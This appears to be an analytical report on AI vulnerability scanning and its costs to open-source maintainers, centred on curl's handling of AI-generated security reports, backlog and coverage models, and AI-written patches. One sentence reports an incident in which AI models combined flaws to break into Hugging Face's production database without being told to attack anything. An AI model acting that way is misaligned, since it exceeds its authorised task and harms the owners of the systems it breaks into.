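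Some evidence suggests that models rate the severity of vulnerabilities too high. In Anthropic's open-source scans, reviewers lowered the ratings of about three in ten of the real flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The maintainers of curl have also downgraded AI reports.

The comparison is one-sided, though, because it starts from the flaws that the model rated highly. If two equally skilled people rated the same thousand flaws, each would mark down some that the other had called high. To find out whether the model is biased, Anthropic would also need reviewers to rate a sample of the findings that the model called low or medium, without seeing the model's ratings. If reviewers moved as many up as down, the model would be imprecise but not biased.

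Maintainers rate many AI findings as serious. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla rated as high severity 14 of the 22 Firefox flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found and 180 of the 271 that Mythos found. Outside the Glasswing ledger, Mosk found that firms with access to Mythos disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws as they otherwise would have, so the growth in their disclosures did not come only from minor flaws.

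### Reachability

A flaw is reachable if an attacker's input can get to the faulty code. Suppose a photo kiosk includes the picture program but prints every picture without a caption. The kiosk never runs the caption code, so customers can't trigger the flaw and its severity there is effectively zero. The published score is still 9.8, because CVSS assessors are instructed to assume a reasonable worst case for flaws in shared code.

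Reachability can therefore change a rating more than any of the eight CVSS answers. It is also one reason some findings that Anthropic counts as valid are not vulnerabilities. Sistany contrasts a flaw in an outdated component that nothing calls, which is worth nothing to an attacker, with a bug in code that reads files from strangers, which may be just as cheap to fix but sells for a high price.

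One route is enough to show that code is reachable, but showing that it is unreachable means ruling out every route. A maintainer may overlook a route or add one later. If the kiosk's maker introduces captions next year, the flaw becomes reachable with no change to the faulty code. A rating that relies on code being unreachable should include the reason, so that someone can recheck it when the program changes.

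### Whether to demand an exploit before a report

One way to settle arguments about severity is to require a working exploit with each report. This would save maintainers a lot of reading but take the finder much more effort. Pesoli and colleagues give a formula for the finder's cost, which includes the effort spent on flaws that turn out not to be exploitable.

Suppose an AI auditor produces 1,000 candidates, of which 500 are real flaws and 100 are exploitable in realistic conditions. Producing and checking the candidates costs $100,000, or $200 for each real flaw. Trying to exploit the 500 real flaws costs another $500 each, or $250,000. The total is $350,000, or $3,500 for each of the 100 flaws proven exploitable. Models that write exploits themselves, such as Mythos Preview, are bringing this cost down.

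The more serious problem is that, under a strict rule, nobody would report the other 400 flaws, even though failing to build an exploit doesn't prove that a more skilled attacker would fail too. A demand for proof also attracts fakes. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) writes that fake AI-written proofs of concept are now common for prominent flaws, and that the most common reason his team at VulnCheck rejects published proofs of concept is that they contain no exploit code.

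A better minimum is an input that the maintainer can run to trigger the fault through a route open to an attacker. This shows that the flaw is real and reachable, and usually takes much less work to produce than an exploit. A full exploit is worth writing when the finder asks for urgent treatment or the maintainer disputes a high rating. If a flaw takes ten minutes to fix, arguing over exploitability may take longer than the repair.

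### Chains of minor flaws

Sorting by severity is risky because attackers combine flaws. Suppose one flaw in the clinic's server, scored 8.1, lets a stranger corrupt memory, but only if he can guess where the program has stored its data. Another flaw, with a low score of 3.7, occasionally leaks a little of the server's memory. The leak can reveal the location he needed to guess, which makes the first flaw far more useful to him.

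In this case a rule of fixing everything above 7 still works, because repairing the serious flaw breaks the chain. The rule fails when every flaw in the chain is minor. For example, one flaw may reveal the usernames of the clinic's staff, and another may allow unlimited guesses at their passwords. Each could score below 7, but together they may let a stranger into the patient records.

It makes more sense to raise the priority of the kinds of minor flaw that chains often need, such as memory leaks and ways out of a browser's sandbox, than to treat every minor flaw as urgent. A set of 1,000 minor flaws has 499,500 possible pairs, and nearly all of them are useless to an attacker. Records of real attacks also help, because a flaw used in a chain counts as exploited whatever its score. EPSS and the catalogues can therefore pick up minor flaws that CVSS would rank last.

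Those records come mostly from years when building a chain took expensive experts. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a way into an iPhone. Sistany points to OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which models combined several flaws to reach Hugging Face's production database, though nobody had told them to attack anything. If chains become cheap to build, attackers will use minor flaws more often than past data suggest, and EPSS scores will reflect this only after the attacks begin.

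Sistany sees the same problem in security certificates. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, a product can pass with known flaws if exploiting them would take more time and expertise than the certificate's assumed attacker has. Evaluators revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attackers' time becomes cheaper. He proposes recording the assumed cost of an attacker's time with each severity judgment, so that reviewers can tell when the judgment is out of date.

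## What reports cost the people who maintain software

In open-source software, each dispute over severity usually takes up a maintainer's time. The fullest public record of this work comes from curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who has worked on curl for nearly thirty years and wrote *The pressure* (2026) about its busiest months, regularly publishes how many security reports arrive and how his team assesses them.

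### Three phases at curl

In 2024, before most reporters used AI, roughly 15% of the security reports sent to curl described a real vulnerability. During 2025, people began sending in reports of flaws that language models had made up, and the share the team could confirm fell below 5%, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The maintainers were therefore reading more than twenty reports for each vulnerability they confirmed. Rejecting a false report can take expert work, because a maintainer may have to trace unfamiliar code, find out whether an attacker controls the input, and try to reproduce the fault (Pesoli and colleagues). Some AI reports in 2025 were good, and Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites a Swedish news report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred.

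curl had a bug bounty, meaning that it paid people for valid reports. When writing a report costs almost nothing, a bounty makes it worth sending in guesses. The team ended the payments at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs, to GitHub. The move was a mistake, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, admits, and curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying.

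The junk reports then almost stopped. By late April, the team was confirming 15–16% of reports, and many of the others described real bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Better models probably contributed more to this change than the end of the bounty did. Developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. Reports to curl were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, even though curl was no longer paying for them.

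Valid reports made more work for curl's maintainers than false ones had. At the low point of 2025, fewer than five of 100 reports were vulnerabilities. In the spring of 2026, curl received about 200 reports in the same length of time, and about 32 were vulnerabilities. The maintainers had twice as many reports to read but more than six times as many flaws to fix. Each confirmed report needs a fix, a CVE and a published advisory, whereas a false one needs only a reply. curl also adapts its security fixes to three older supported versions, which meant 43 patches for the December release, according to Stenberg's newsletter of December 5, 2026.

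By late May, more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concerns about his working hours (quoted in Willison, 2026). In April, he had thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and he expected at least 6 in the next release. By his June 12 newsletter, 18 were queued for release. By his October 9 newsletter, 24 were queued for a later release, a record for one release. With the 19 waiting in December, those four releases alone account for at least 67.

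Many reports fall near the line between a bug and a vulnerability. In one April week the team received seven reports and confirmed one (Stenberg's newsletter of April 11, 2026). The next week, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then withdrew it as "just a bug" (his newsletter of April 18, 2026). By October, all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) calls them "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy", but adds that AI is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as are human reporters.

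### curl's verdict on OSS Scanner

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. No person checks the scanner's reports before they are sent. curl enrolled at the end of October, and on November 5 it received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one of them medium severity and the rest low.

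*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says that the team accepted five reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The team judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report flagged correct code, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

VulnCheck's count of 19 rejected out of 34 covers the same batch at an earlier date. Stenberg posted the 45 reports on curl's public tracker over several days to spare his team, and 34 were up when VulnCheck counted. Poireault also links the two totals.

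| Status of the 45 reports | VulnCheck, November 9 | Stenberg, November 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as a low-severity vulnerability | 6 | 5 |
| Judged not to be a vulnerability | 19 | 40 |
| Posted, awaiting assessment | 9 | 0 |
| Not yet posted | 11 | 0 |

The team must have changed its mind about at least one of the six early acceptances, which is another sign of how hard the distinction is to draw.

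Of curl's 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real bugs, but curl counted only 5 (11%) as vulnerabilities. The other 36 bugs also arrived labeled as vulnerabilities, so the team had to assess each one as a possible security flaw. VulnCheck took curl's rejections as a reason to doubt Glasswing's 94.2% true-positive rate, but that rate counts every real bug, so curl's 11% doesn't contradict it.

The 11% is not directly comparable with April's 16%, because curl has since raised its requirements for calling a flaw a low-severity vulnerability. This change probably also explains part of the rise in the share of reports that were ordinary bugs, from an average of 43% earlier in the year to 80% in this batch.

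Other AI-assisted batches had mixed results. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, reported 22 issues to curl, and the curl team had confirmed one as a vulnerability by the end of the following week. AISLE, which sells AI security tools, sent 29 reports in August and counts six CVEs from its work (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Its reports came just after Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had stopped finding new issues in curl, so maintainers can't assume that the work is over when one scanner stops finding issues.

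Stenberg was glad to have the bugs reported, but wrote that curl might reconsider its participation if the findings stayed this trivial. A second batch of 25 findings, all rated low, arrived in the first week of December. The team put off looking at them until after curl's release.

### Other projects and the bounty platforms

Liu and colleagues collect similar accounts from elsewhere. By March 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, noticed that low-quality AI submissions were giving way to what he called "real reports". A month earlier, the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging component, had said that AI-generated security reports were taking up a lot of volunteers' time and disrupting normal development.

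Organizations that pay for reports have also cut back. HackerOne paused some bounties in April, and Google stopped taking certain reports to its open-source reward program on October 1. Liu and colleagues cite headlines that attribute HackerOne's pause to a "remediation crisis" and Google's to an "AI spam surge." Junk reports had died out at curl by autumn, but not everywhere if the Google headline is right.

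### A study of 120,918 bug reports

These accounts come from people who were under pressure, and curl may be unusual. Liu and colleagues looked for the same changes across 101 projects. They started with the most popular GitHub projects in eight programming languages, kept the 376 that were active but not enormous, picked 100 of those at random and added the Linux kernel. These projects received 120,918 bug reports between January 2024 and September 2026.

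The researchers had a language model, GLM 5.3, read each report and the discussion below it for evidence of how the reporter had used AI. It labeled 396 reports as AI-discovered, meaning that AI noticed the bug first, and 2,508 as AI-assisted, meaning that a person ran into the bug and AI helped to investigate or describe it. Maintainers suspected AI use in another 96. These 3,000 reports are 2.5% of the total, but the share rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. The model also read the maintainers' replies to determine whether they had judged the bug valid.

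| | AI-discovered | AI-assisted | No sign of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 25.5% | 32.5% | 29.2% |
| Judged invalid | 12.1% | 20.6% | 27.8% |
| No clear verdict | 62.4% | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Valid, among those with a verdict | 67.8% | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| Maintainer actions in the first 30 days | 0.93 | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Reports involving AI seem more reliable in the fourth row, but the difference disappears among reports from the same project and quarter. Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter, but over the same period the share with no verdict grew from 43% to 52%. If maintainers settle the clear cases first and leave the doubtful ones, validity improved less among all reports than among those with a verdict.

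Reports were also more likely to be judged valid when AI had helped to reproduce or test the bug. The odds of a valid verdict were 2.25 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into 69%. The odds were 1.42 times as high when AI had helped with diagnosis, and AI help with writing made no detectable difference. These are correlations, and the reporters who test may be more careful in general.

In the same study, maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-made reproducers (the inputs or scripts that trigger a bug) and 5.1% of the others. The 23.5% figure is 8 out of 34, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 40%. The figure may also be too high, because people may be more likely to mention that AI made a reproducer after it has failed.

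Maintainers mostly left AI-discovered bugs alone. Fewer than a fifth of the reports on these bugs received a reply. Of the 160 that maintainers closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. Compared with other reports from the same project and quarter, AI-discovered reports received about 0.9 fewer maintainer actions, while AI-assisted reports received about 0.5 more, mostly for checking. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to look into a bug that no user has hit, especially when no reporter is around to answer questions. Stenberg likewise found that most of OSS Scanner's bugs were ones no user had run into.

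The study's main weakness is that a language model produced the labels. A second model relabeled everything and three people settled the disagreements, but this would not catch errors that both models made. The study can also detect AI use only when someone mentions or suspects it, so the "no sign of AI" group must include many reports by people who used AI and didn't mention it. This would hide real differences between the groups.

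The data also cover public reports of all kinds of bugs, while curl received its security reports through HackerOne for most of this period. The total number of bug reports in the 101 projects stayed fairly stable, with no surge like curl's. That doesn't contradict Stenberg, because a maintainer can ignore an ordinary bug report much more safely than a security report.

### The cost of one accepted finding

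Pesoli and colleagues give a formula for what an accepted finding costs:

cost per accepted finding = (*C_G* + *C_V* + *C_R* + *C_T*) ÷ (*N* × *π*).

*C_G* is the cost of generating candidates with the model, and *C_V* is the cost of checking them. *C_R* is the cost of packaging each valid finding with a patch, tests and an explanation. *C_T* is the cost of the maintainer's review and release work. *N* is the number of candidates, and *π* is the share of them that are valid.

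Suppose a company spends $20,000 on a model that produces 1,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Each takes two hours to check, and 40% are valid. Each valid finding takes another five hours to package and review, and labor costs $100 an hour.

| Cost | Calculation | Total | Per accepted finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | | $20,000 | $50 |
| Checking | 1,000 × 2 × $100 | $200,000 | $500 |
| Packaging and review | 400 × 5 × $100 | $200,000 | $500 |
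| All costs | | $420,000 | $1,050 |

A free model would lower the cost per accepted finding only to $1,000, while cutting the checking time to one hour would lower it to $800. A better model can be worth a much higher price. If it cost twice as much but half of its candidates were valid, the cost per accepted finding would fall to $980. If only 11% were valid, as in curl's batch, the cost would be $2,500.

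The $50 may be too low. Anthropic said that a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on one target cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, which Pesoli and colleagues convert to at most $417 to $833 each. At that price the model would cost about as much as the checking. They also guess that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check a report, so the example's checking time is at the slow end. The 40% is high compared with their Firefox case, in which Claude Opus 4.6's 112 reports yielded 22 vulnerabilities, or about 20%.

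The formula gives the same $1,050 whoever does the work, but who does it matters a great deal to maintainers. Suppose three of the five hours go on packaging and two on the maintainer's review. If the company checks and packages everything, maintainers spend 800 hours on 400 findings, or two hours per finding. If the company sends all 1,000 candidates straight from the model, maintainers spend 4,000 hours, or ten hours per finding.

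For this reason, Pesoli and colleagues propose measuring open-source work by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. If every accepted finding is fixed, the careful company scores 0.5 and the careless one 0.1, although both could announce the same 400 vulnerabilities. This is a good measure, but hardly anyone records maintainers' hours. It also counts all fixes equally, so an auditor could raise its score by sending trivial patches. It therefore needs a breakdown by severity.

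The hours maintainers spend per accepted fix also depend on what counts as one. If curl's maintainers spent two hours on each of the 45 reports, they spent 18 hours per accepted vulnerability, but only about two per real problem they learned about.

### Displaced work or a gift

Minor security reports take maintainers' time from other work, some of which might protect users more. Daniel Stenberg wrote in May that security reports took precedence over everything else in the curl project. According to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, curl plans to remove several old features, such as the NTLM login method and the SMB file-sharing protocol. Removing code also removes every flaw in it, including those that nobody has found.

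There is little evidence that the reports displaced regular work at curl. The team merged at least 166 bug fixes in 23 days in September, and more people will have contributed code in 2026 than in any earlier year. Stenberg seems to have handled much of the load by working longer hours, a burden that doesn't show up as work left undone. Projects with fewer people may have no spare hours, and the Log4j maintainers' complaint suggests that some regular work stopped on Log4j.

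People who see true reports as a gift can cite curl's October release, which was due to fix 24 vulnerabilities, one of high severity, and came out about two weeks early. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI reports. He says the flaws exist whether or not anyone reports them, and that pretending otherwise would betray curl's users. He also expects attackers to find the same problems with the same tools.

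He thinks somebody else would probably have reported Anthropic's 45 findings if Anthropic hadn't. In that case Anthropic's reports gave users little extra protection, but they also took little extra time from the maintainers, who would have received the same reports from other people, perhaps several times over.

Whether the work is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on severity. In a program as widely installed as curl, fixing one high-severity flaw can justify weeks of work. Spending 90 hours on five low-severity flaws is much harder to justify, unless the ordinary bugs were also worth fixing.

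### Ways to lower the cost

Opt-in scanning lets maintainers control one source of reports and leave if the findings are poor. It doesn't reduce the work of checking reports or limit those from other sources. It also suits well-staffed projects best, because a project that is already overwhelmed may need the scan just as much but can't deal with the results.

Requiring a reproducer works well against made-up flaws. Liu and colleagues tested this by sending maintainers 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. They reran each reproducer on the latest version, had a colleague review the claim, and kept a person available to answer questions. Maintainers accepted 37 reports, rejected two, and had not decided on the rest. The 70% acceptance rate is far above the 25.5% for AI-discovered bugs in their main data, although fuzzing tends to produce bugs that are easier to confirm.

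A reproducer is much less useful for telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Anthropic's 45 findings in curl came with reproducers, but 36 were ordinary bugs. Writing a reproducer used to be hard work that showed a reporter was serious, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. Requiring reproducers to trigger the bug through a route open to an attacker would filter out more ordinary bugs.

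A patch attached to a report can save the maintainer from writing the fix. Some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone at curl had to work through the long report and write the fix. AI-written patches may not work, and even a correct one needs review.

AISLE found a way to report bugs that makes less work for maintainers. In September it sent curl 160 issues, many with patches, and said that they were not vulnerabilities. The curl team agreed that most were genuine and fixed the ones it wanted in whatever order it liked, with no deadline (Stenberg's newsletter of September 25, 2026). AISLE's Joshua Rogers also became the fourth most frequent contributor of code changes to curl in 2026. Anthropic's email to curl included 23 findings labeled as ordinary bugs, so its scanner can already distinguish these from vulnerabilities, but its threshold for calling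 a bug a vulnerability did not match curl's.

curl has also begun to handle minor vulnerabilities in public. Each report starts with a label showing that it awaits assessment, and anyone can argue for a different verdict (Stenberg, in *Category Archives*). This spreads the work over more people, but attackers can read the reports as well, which is a risk if they can combine several minor flaws.

Of these remedies, only funding adds hours. Pesoli and colleagues argue that companies relying on open-source software should pay for the checking and packaging before they report anything. In the example, the company would then bear $340,000 of the $420,000 and leave maintainers with 800 hours of review. Someone could pay for those hours too, but it takes time to find or train people who know the code. Bug bounties pay people who find flaws but usually not those who fix them. Google's reward programs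 paid more than $17 million in 2025, enough to buy 170,000 hours of maintainers' time at $100 an hour.

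## Backlogs, fixes and installed patches

A project with limited time can fix only so many flaws a week. When valid findings arrive faster than that, the rest wait in a backlog. A finished fix protects users only after they install it.

### How a backlog grows

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models a backlog as a queue. Each week *a* valid findings arrive, and the team fixes at most *μ* of the findings that are waiting, so the backlog *B* changes by

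*a* − min(*B*, *μ*),

where min means the smaller of the two. If *a* is below *μ*, the team keeps up. If *a* is above *μ*, the backlog grows for as long as that lasts.

Suppose 60 valid findings arrive each week and the team can fix 40. The backlog grows by 20 a week, so after 26 weeks 520 findings are waiting. If the team fixes them in order of arrival, a finding that arrives at that point waits 520 ÷ 40 = 13 weeks, and one that arrives after a full year waits 26 weeks.

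Suppose an AI auditor doubles the arrivals to 120 a week. The team still fixes 40, so after 26 weeks the backlog is 2,080 instead of 520. The extra discovery can still lower risk, because the team has more findings to choose from. If one finding in ten is dangerous, 12 dangerous findings arrive each week instead of 6.

| How the team picks its 40 | Dangerous flaws fixed a week, 60 arriving | Dangerous flaws fixed a week, 120 arriving |
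|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 4 |
| Dangerous ones first | 6 | 12 |
| Dangerous ones first, but it can sort only 60 findings a week | 6 | 6 |

A team that can recognize the dangerous flaws fixes twice as many of them in the same hours. The benefit disappears if sorting is also a bottleneck. Faghani assumes that sorting gets worse as the load rises, in which case the team could do worse than the last row shows.

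The backlog need not grow forever. An auditor's early findings come mostly from old code, and once it has worked through that code, findings can arrive only as fast as developers write new flaws. If they write 30 a week, the backlog of 520 shrinks by 10 a week and is gone in a year, but if they write 50, it keeps growing. In this model, the auditor's speed doesn't matter in the long run, because a slow auditor leaves flaws to pile up until it finds them as fast as developers write them.

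Faghani also concludes that faster discovery raises the risk of attack, but this follows from his model's assumption that only known, unfixed flaws expose a system to attack. Under that assumption, finding a flaw can only add risk until someone fixes it. Rescorla allowed for attackers finding the flaw themselves, which is much more likely now that they have AI models too. Faghani's conclusion that the backlog grows is better supported, since it holds wherever fixes are limited as he assumes.

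His simulation of 260 connected systems uses numbers he acknowledges are invented, so it illustrates the model but doesn't test it. With AI speeding up discovery eightfold, doubling the team's fixing capacity lowered his risk score to 0.66, compared with 0.83 for segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a break-in can't spread. Doing both gave 0.62. These results fit poorly with his summary, which suggests that segmentation can limit the damage more than faster fixing.

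### Remediation coverage

Remediation coverage is the number of vulnerabilities fixed divided by the number identified, over a stated scope. In the first example it is 40 out of 60, or 67%. (The coverage of a priority rule, the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects, is a different measure.)

Sistany wants vendors to calculate remediation coverage for each release when they decide whether to ship it, and he proposes rules for counting identified and fixed vulnerabilities. A finding counts as identified once someone has confirmed it, checked that it isn't a duplicate and tied it to the release. Raw scanner output doesn't count, because including it would make a company with five overlapping scanners look worse than one that ran a single scanner well. A vulnerability counts as fixed only if the flaw is gone from the shipped product. If the picture program's maker blocks long captions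 with a firewall rule without changing the code, the flaw still counts as unfixed, though the company can list the workaround separately. By these rules, Glasswing's 12.4% is not a true coverage figure, since most of the reports were unconfirmed when Anthropic sent them.

A company can raise its coverage, the share of known flaws it fixes, by scanning less. Suppose a product has 100 flaws. A thorough scan finds all of them and the company fixes 60, so coverage is 60%. If it had switched off half its scanning, found 50 flaws and fixed 45, its coverage would have been 90%. But the product would have shipped with 55 flaws instead of 40, and the company wouldn't have known about 50 of them.

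Sistany proposes publishing the scan's scope and settings next to the ratio, so that buyers can see when a company has searched less. He concedes that the ratio alone does not prevent cheating. He also knows of no vendor-side figure for release coverage, so for now the public data measure only how well organizations patch the software they run.

### Whether the dangerous flaws stay unfixed

Sistany thinks a company that fixes 60% of its known flaws removes less than 60% of the danger. Teams tend to do the easy repairs first, and a repair is harder when it changes the design or touches something that other parts of the system depend on. Flaws that need such repairs are often valuable to attackers, for much the same reasons. He expects better AI repair tools to strengthen this bias, because they will clear the easy cases first.

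He raises a counterexample himself, a valuable but easily fixed bug in code that reads strangers' files. The caption flaw is such a bug, since adding one length check fixes it.

The counterexample's importance depends on how common such bugs are. Suppose a company has 100 known flaws, 20 of them dangerous, and fixes the 60 cheapest.

| Where the dangerous flaws are | Among the 60 cheap ones | Among the 40 expensive ones | Dangerous share of what stays unfixed |
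|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the design | 4 | 16 | 40% |
| Spread evenly | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| Mostly simple mistakes in exposed code | 16 | 4 | 10% |

The available evidence slightly favors the last row. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports the five weaknesses that Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of data breaches, found most common on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Four of the five are types of memory error, and many such errors have short fixes. But CISA lists a flaw only if it has a clear remedy, so its list would omit design flaws that nobody can fix.

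Sistany's argument is therefore plausible for flaws in a system's design but wrong for a large class of others. A team can also avoid the bias by prioritizing fixes by danger rather than cost. A company could check its own case by calculating coverage separately for its high-severity flaws, using data it already has.

### Lists of unfixed flaws, and the law

Recording the 520 waiting flaws adds a danger beyond the flaws themselves, because an attacker who steals the list gets flaws that someone has already located, confirmed and rated. Sistany thinks such a list is worth more to an attacker than the source code, which the attacker would still have to search. Companies typically keep these lists in the same issue tracker as everything else, with the same access rules. He recommends tighter access, monitoring, and limits on how long companies keep the records.

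Information about unfixed flaws sometimes leaks. In October 2026 someone posted unpatched Linux kernel bugs to a public mailing list instead of the private one, and news of two serious flaws in PHP, a language many websites run on, leaked a day before the fix was due (Gradle's *Let's Talk About Black October* (2026)). Those were mistakes made during disclosure, whereas a stolen tracker could expose hundreds of flaws at once.

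A company with such a list usually doesn't have to tell anyone about it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products sold in the EU, has required vendors to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. According to Sistany, a vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, including for products already on the market. A vendor that finds a flaw, rates it critical and ships the product anyway has no duty to report it until an attacker uses it. The Act's rules on handling and fixing vulnerabilities start on December 11, 2027, and Sistany reads them as requiring vendors to have a process, but not to fix any particular flaw before any particular release.

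A compliance specialist objected to Sistany that vendors have a good reason to fix flaws they find themselves, since that spares them the 24-hour scramble later. Sistany agrees, but says this changes the order in which flaws are fixed, not how many. He adds that it draws effort toward flaws that outsiders are likely to find. That order seems roughly right, though, because those flaws have the highest *p* in the formula for risk reduced.

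If vendors had to report every flaw they know about, they might look for fewer, since that would be the easiest way to comply. CISA's Directive 26-04 partly solves this problem for US federal agencies. The deadline for a fix starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency records it on one of its own systems, whichever comes first. Agencies' systems automatically report their flaws to a CISA dashboard, so CISA would notice if an agency stopped looking. No authority has a comparable record of the flaws vendors know about.

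### From the main code to the user's machine

OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) points out that maintainers generally have no control over whether vendors ship a fix or operators install it. PHP powers roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, so many operators had to act on its October fixes.

PHP released fixes for the two flaws on October 21. According to Gradle, Amazon's decoy machines had recorded the first attempt to exploit them four days earlier. The EU's response team told anyone who couldn't patch to take their PHP applications offline, and dozens of public websites were down for hours. Follow-up work on a 2024 audit had found early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws. The PHP Foundation blamed limited resources and weak decision-making for some of what went wrong.

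Some fixes never make it into a release. Projects usually fix a flaw in their main line of code and then copy, or "backport", the fix into the versions people use. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, who works at Orca Security, describes finding many cases where maintainers had skipped the second step. Most of these maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the change itself often cited a security advisory. But backporting is mostly manual, and small teams forget it or set up automation that they don't use. The result is worse than an ordinary unfixed flaw, because attackers can learn where to look from the code's public history. Nisimi reports thousands of results. His company sells security products, and he hasn't said how many of these flaws are serious, but even a few hundred would mean that a count of fixes merged into the main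 code overstates how many fixes users can install.

The best data on patch installation come from Verizon's 2026 report, which covers how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The table combines CyberScoop's figures with the share of flaws left untouched, which Sistany cites.

| | Previous year | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
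| Listed flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Listed flaws left entirely untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of listed flaws an organization had to patch | 11 | 16 |

Attackers are known to use these flaws, so there is little excuse for leaving them. AI auditing can't explain the decline, because the data are older than the latest models, as Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026)), and the figures fit that explanation well. An organization that fully fixed 38% of 11 flaws one year and 26% of 16 the next would have fixed about four both times, as expected if it could fix only a constant number each year. This is a rough check, because it multiplies a median by an overall share.

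### Why time to fix misleads

Suppose a company has 100 flaws, fixes 60 of them in an average of nine days, and leaves the other 40 open. The next year it has 150 flaws and again fixes 60 in an average of nine days. The average time to fix hasn't changed, but 90 flaws are now open instead of 40.

Verizon's 43-day median has the same weakness. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, too few to calculate a median for all of them, so the 43 days must describe only the flaws they fully fixed. Anthropic's two-week average for Glasswing patches also left out unfixed bugs.

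A survival curve avoids this problem by showing what share of flaws is still open after each week. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses this method on more than a billion records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Each record is one flaw on one machine. The median time to close a record stayed at nine days, but the share still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%. About 9%, or roughly 47 million records, look likely to stay open indefinitely.

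Abbasi's figures show organizations closing many more records, though the load grew faster. The number of records rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year, or 78%. Based on the shares still open, organizations closed about 216 million within 28 days in the first year and about 343 million in the second, an increase of 59%. Some of both increases may come from Qualys scanning more machines. These figures are less bleak than Abbasi's argument that no extra staff or tools can close the gap and that only automated patching, which Qualys sells, will.

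The Qualys and Verizon data can both be right. A company may patch many more machines than the year before and still fully fix no more flaws, if a few forgotten machines keep each flaw open. Old flaws can last for years this way. Orca Security reports that 46.2% of organizations are still exposed to Log4Shell, a Log4j flaw that became public in 2021. That figure comes from Orca's own customers, so it may be higher or lower elsewhere.

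More flaws don't always mean more work for the people who install patches. An administrator gets Microsoft's Windows fixes in one monthly update, so hundreds of fixes may need only one round of testing. The number of separate products to update and how often updates break something are probably better measures of an administrator's workload than the number of CVEs.

### Patches written by AI

AI models can both find flaws and write patches, which might raise the number of flaws a team can fix. Sistany cites research systems that produce "plausible" patches for more than 80% of the flaws in standard benchmarks. A plausible patch stops the original exploit and passes the program's existing tests, but it may leave other routes to the flaw open.

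1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a harder test called FLAWED. The researchers chose six vulnerabilities with an average CVSS score above 9. Each was less than two months old, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the real fix in training, and each needed changes in several places in the code (*Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026)). They tested ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on each flaw with nine prompts and three setups, repeating every combination 20 times, which produced 6,480 patches. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. The researchers dropped 400 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix, and sorted the remaining 6,080 by outcome. The last three rows come from TechRadar's *Shock horror*.

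| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. When the prompt contained only correct guidance, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. For example, one vulnerability let attackers feed text to an unsafe expression evaluator. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the text instead of switching to a safe evaluator, which was the right repair.

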